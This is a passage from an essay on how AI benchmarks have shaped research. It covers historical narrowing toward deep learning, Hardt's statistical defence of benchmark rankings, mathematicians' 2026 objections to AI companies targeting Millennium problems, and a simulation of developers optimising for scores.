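The data end in June 2021, and the later evidence is indirect. *LAND* (2026) found that researchers in neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's nerve cells, cite about 14 datasets for each new one that appears. This suggests that they often reuse datasets, but it doesn't show whether one dataset dominates. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains of science since 2015. Older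 statistical methods such as linear regression have stagnated or fallen behind. The range of methods has narrowed, but perhaps only because scientists found that deep learning suits their questions better.

Companies that launch language models now choose from dozens of benchmarks, so depending on a single dataset is probably less of a problem for them. But they can still neglect any ability that is hard to score.

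### What benchmarking may have displaced

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to argue that until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged work mainly as other scientists do, through peer review and slow agreement about which ideas were useful. The researchers had many theories of how to build a thinking machine, but they split into hostile camps and failed to deliver what they had promised, and their funding shrank.

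The American government pushed the field toward measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the modern benchmark to DARPA's Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same prediction problem, trains on one part of a shared dataset, and competes for the best score on the other part. This let researchers agree on who was ahead without agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

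Koch and Peterson believe this made the field very productive but also narrower. Benchmarks usually score models on accuracy, not on how easy they are to explain or how much they cost to run. Deep learning did especially well under this system because more data and computing power fairly reliably make it more accurate. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which reviews their work, lists several approaches that faded after about 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. If researchers need a record score to publish in a leading journal or conference, improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one.

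It is hard to tell how much of this was distortion, because researchers also abandon methods when better ones come along, and the decline of support vector machines would look the same either way. Koch and Peterson also think the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it gave up its freedom to judge itself, which counts against a simple complaint. To show a loss, someone would have to find a neglected approach that later proved valuable and establish that low benchmark scores had held it back.

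### How shared tests helped newcomers

A shared test makes it harder for prestigious researchers to ignore a better method, as DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark did with simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine says the result helped bring on the funding slump, while Koch and Peterson treat benchmarks as the government's remedy for a slump already under way. In both accounts, the benchmark exposed methods that had been supported because of their reputation.

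Shared data also let small groups test their methods without paying to collect and label examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online for anyone to download.

Neural networks benefited most from benchmarks. In 2012 a network called AlexNet made far fewer mistakes on the ImageNet benchmark than its competitors, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this as the widely accepted start of the turn to deep learning. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning had carried "a lot of stigma". He thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might never have done so.

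Benchmarks can reward large advances as well as small improvements, as AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition showed. But AlexNet could win because some researchers had kept working on neural networks while they were out of favour. A benchmark helps an unpopular idea only once the idea produces high scores. If every funder and conference demanded record scores, few people could work on an idea that needed another ten years to produce them.

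Newcomers may also find it harder to win now. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that competitive AI systems have become so expensive that prestige, citations and influence go increasingly to laboratories with industry money. They think this can happen without any wrongdoing, because each laboratory's decision to compete can be defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure how many good ideas have been held back.

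### Hardt's "mistake"

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". He explains that the rules of statistics call for locking the test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years. Hardt considers the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is that researchers mainly needed correct rankings, and ImageNet's rankings survived years of repeated use. Hardt's group has found that rankings can also survive wrong labels. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the group's work. When annotators are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to collect only one label for each example and spend the rest of the budget on more examples.

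Suppose two models take a yes-or-no test in which each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. One model is right 80% of the time and the other 75%. The first model's answers will match the labels 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) and the second's 65%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, but the better model still leads.

Taking a majority vote of three labels per example would cut the error rate to 10.4% and widen the measured gap between the models to about 4 points. But for the same money, the test would have only a third as many examples, making the chance error in the gap 1.73 times as large. Single labels therefore separate the models more reliably. This holds only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the models' answers. The question filter for Humanity's Last Exam broke that condition because it selected questions that models had answered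 differently from the answer key.

Some obvious fixes can also work less well than expected. In a dynamic benchmark, people keep adding examples that current models get wrong, so the test gets harder as models improve. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

All of this is a strong defence against indicator corruption, at least where developers have similar training data, but it bears much less on process distortion. A benchmark can rank image classifiers perfectly while too many people work on classifying images. Hardt can show that benchmarks were compatible with great progress, and AlexNet makes it likely that benchmarks sped it up. But the success of deep learning is a single piece of history, and nobody can rerun the 2010s with a different way of judging research, so it remains open whether another system would have produced a broader field.

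### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians have recently accused AI companies of this kind of distortion. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that the matter was too urgent for wider consultation. The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, came out of a broader community effort.

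The Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, which they call "detrimental to the science of mathematics" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). They see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the reasoning of 25 Fields medallists in more detail. Famous problems have served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook, which can take decades. Companies have announced some solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists also worry about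 students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems.

Goodhart's original law fits this argument better than Campbell's. Solved problems were a reasonable measure of insight as long as people had to gain insight to solve them. A company that aims directly at the solution can weaken that relation without cheating and with a correct proof.

An AI company that chases a mathematics score also loses little if young mathematicians learn less, whereas engineers who neglect their users to climb a leaderboard may eventually lose customers. Jim Portegies, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, says that AI companies value mathematics mainly because training on it improves a model's general reasoning. siliconreckoner translates his remarks from Dutch in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*.

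### Replies from mathematicians and others

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so, while others feel the reverse. Gowers argues that the field has benefited from having both. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who also did not sign, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that mathematics is "very much a goal-oriented endeavor".

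Gowers also gives a good example of what the medallists fear losing. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. This helped him understand the subject much better when he later met it in class. A child with a chatbot could still do this, but would need some self-control not to ask for the answer.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen and Levent Doğan. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the competing AI companies, expects the objections to seem weaker over time. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Doğan agrees that understanding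 matters most, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for publishing results. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for getting very good at what the profession rewards.

Doğan's point is persuasive, and some mathematicians had already reached it by examining their own field. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the field had mistaken theorems for its product long before AI models existed. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) observes that mathematicians chose the Millennium problems themselves and put prizes on them to attract attention, so companies took over an existing benchmark. This makes the profession partly responsible, but it doesn't resolve the worry about what happens when machines can increase the number of results so quickly.

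The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September, so the concern is widespread. It may also be growing, since Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier. But the signatures aren't evidence that mathematical work has got worse, and the predicted damage would take years to appear. Researchers could look for this damage by checking whether mathematicians explain AI's proofs and reuse their methods, and whether students stop attempting the problems that companies target.

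### A simulated market for scores

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how scores steer investment. Six imaginary developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while funders, a regulator and the media react to the results. The developers' decisions come from either language models or fixed rules. Each AI model has six abilities, such as coding, safety and communication, and each of the 13 benchmarks weights them differently.

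Developers don't know exactly how much each ability counts towards a score, but they learn from their results which investments raise it. Funders favour developers with high scores, who then have more to invest. Customers use scores to help choose a product, but their satisfaction depends on how good it is at the things they need.

Suppose a benchmark weights coding at 0.8 and communication at 0.2, while customers' needs correspond to weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A model with 60 points in each ability scores 60 and gives customers 60 points of satisfaction. If its developer can add 10 points to one ability, improving coding raises the score to 68 and satisfaction to 64, while improving communication raises the score to 62 and satisfaction to 66. A developer whose funding depends on the score will choose coding. Customers then get 64 points of satisfaction instead of 66, even though the benchmark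 accurately measured its chosen mix of abilities and nobody cheated.

Dave and colleagues then tested a popular remedy, keeping a benchmark's questions and weights private. The gap between score and satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few, depending on which abilities the private weights gave more credit. Secrecy can't correct a test that rewards the wrong things, even though it prevents developers from studying the test.

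Given its assumptions, the simulation can show that competition and investment are enough to produce such a gap, but not how large the gap is in reality. The team set customers' needs by hand and made the benchmarks weight reasoning and coding more heavily, on average, than customers did, so part of the gap was there from the start. Published scores could also never fall, which let lucky results accumulate. For these reasons, Dave and colleagues call the simulation a hypothesis generator. Its most useful prediction is that private tests will sometimes make matters worse. Researchers could check this by comparing real customers' satisfaction before and after a benchmark goes private.
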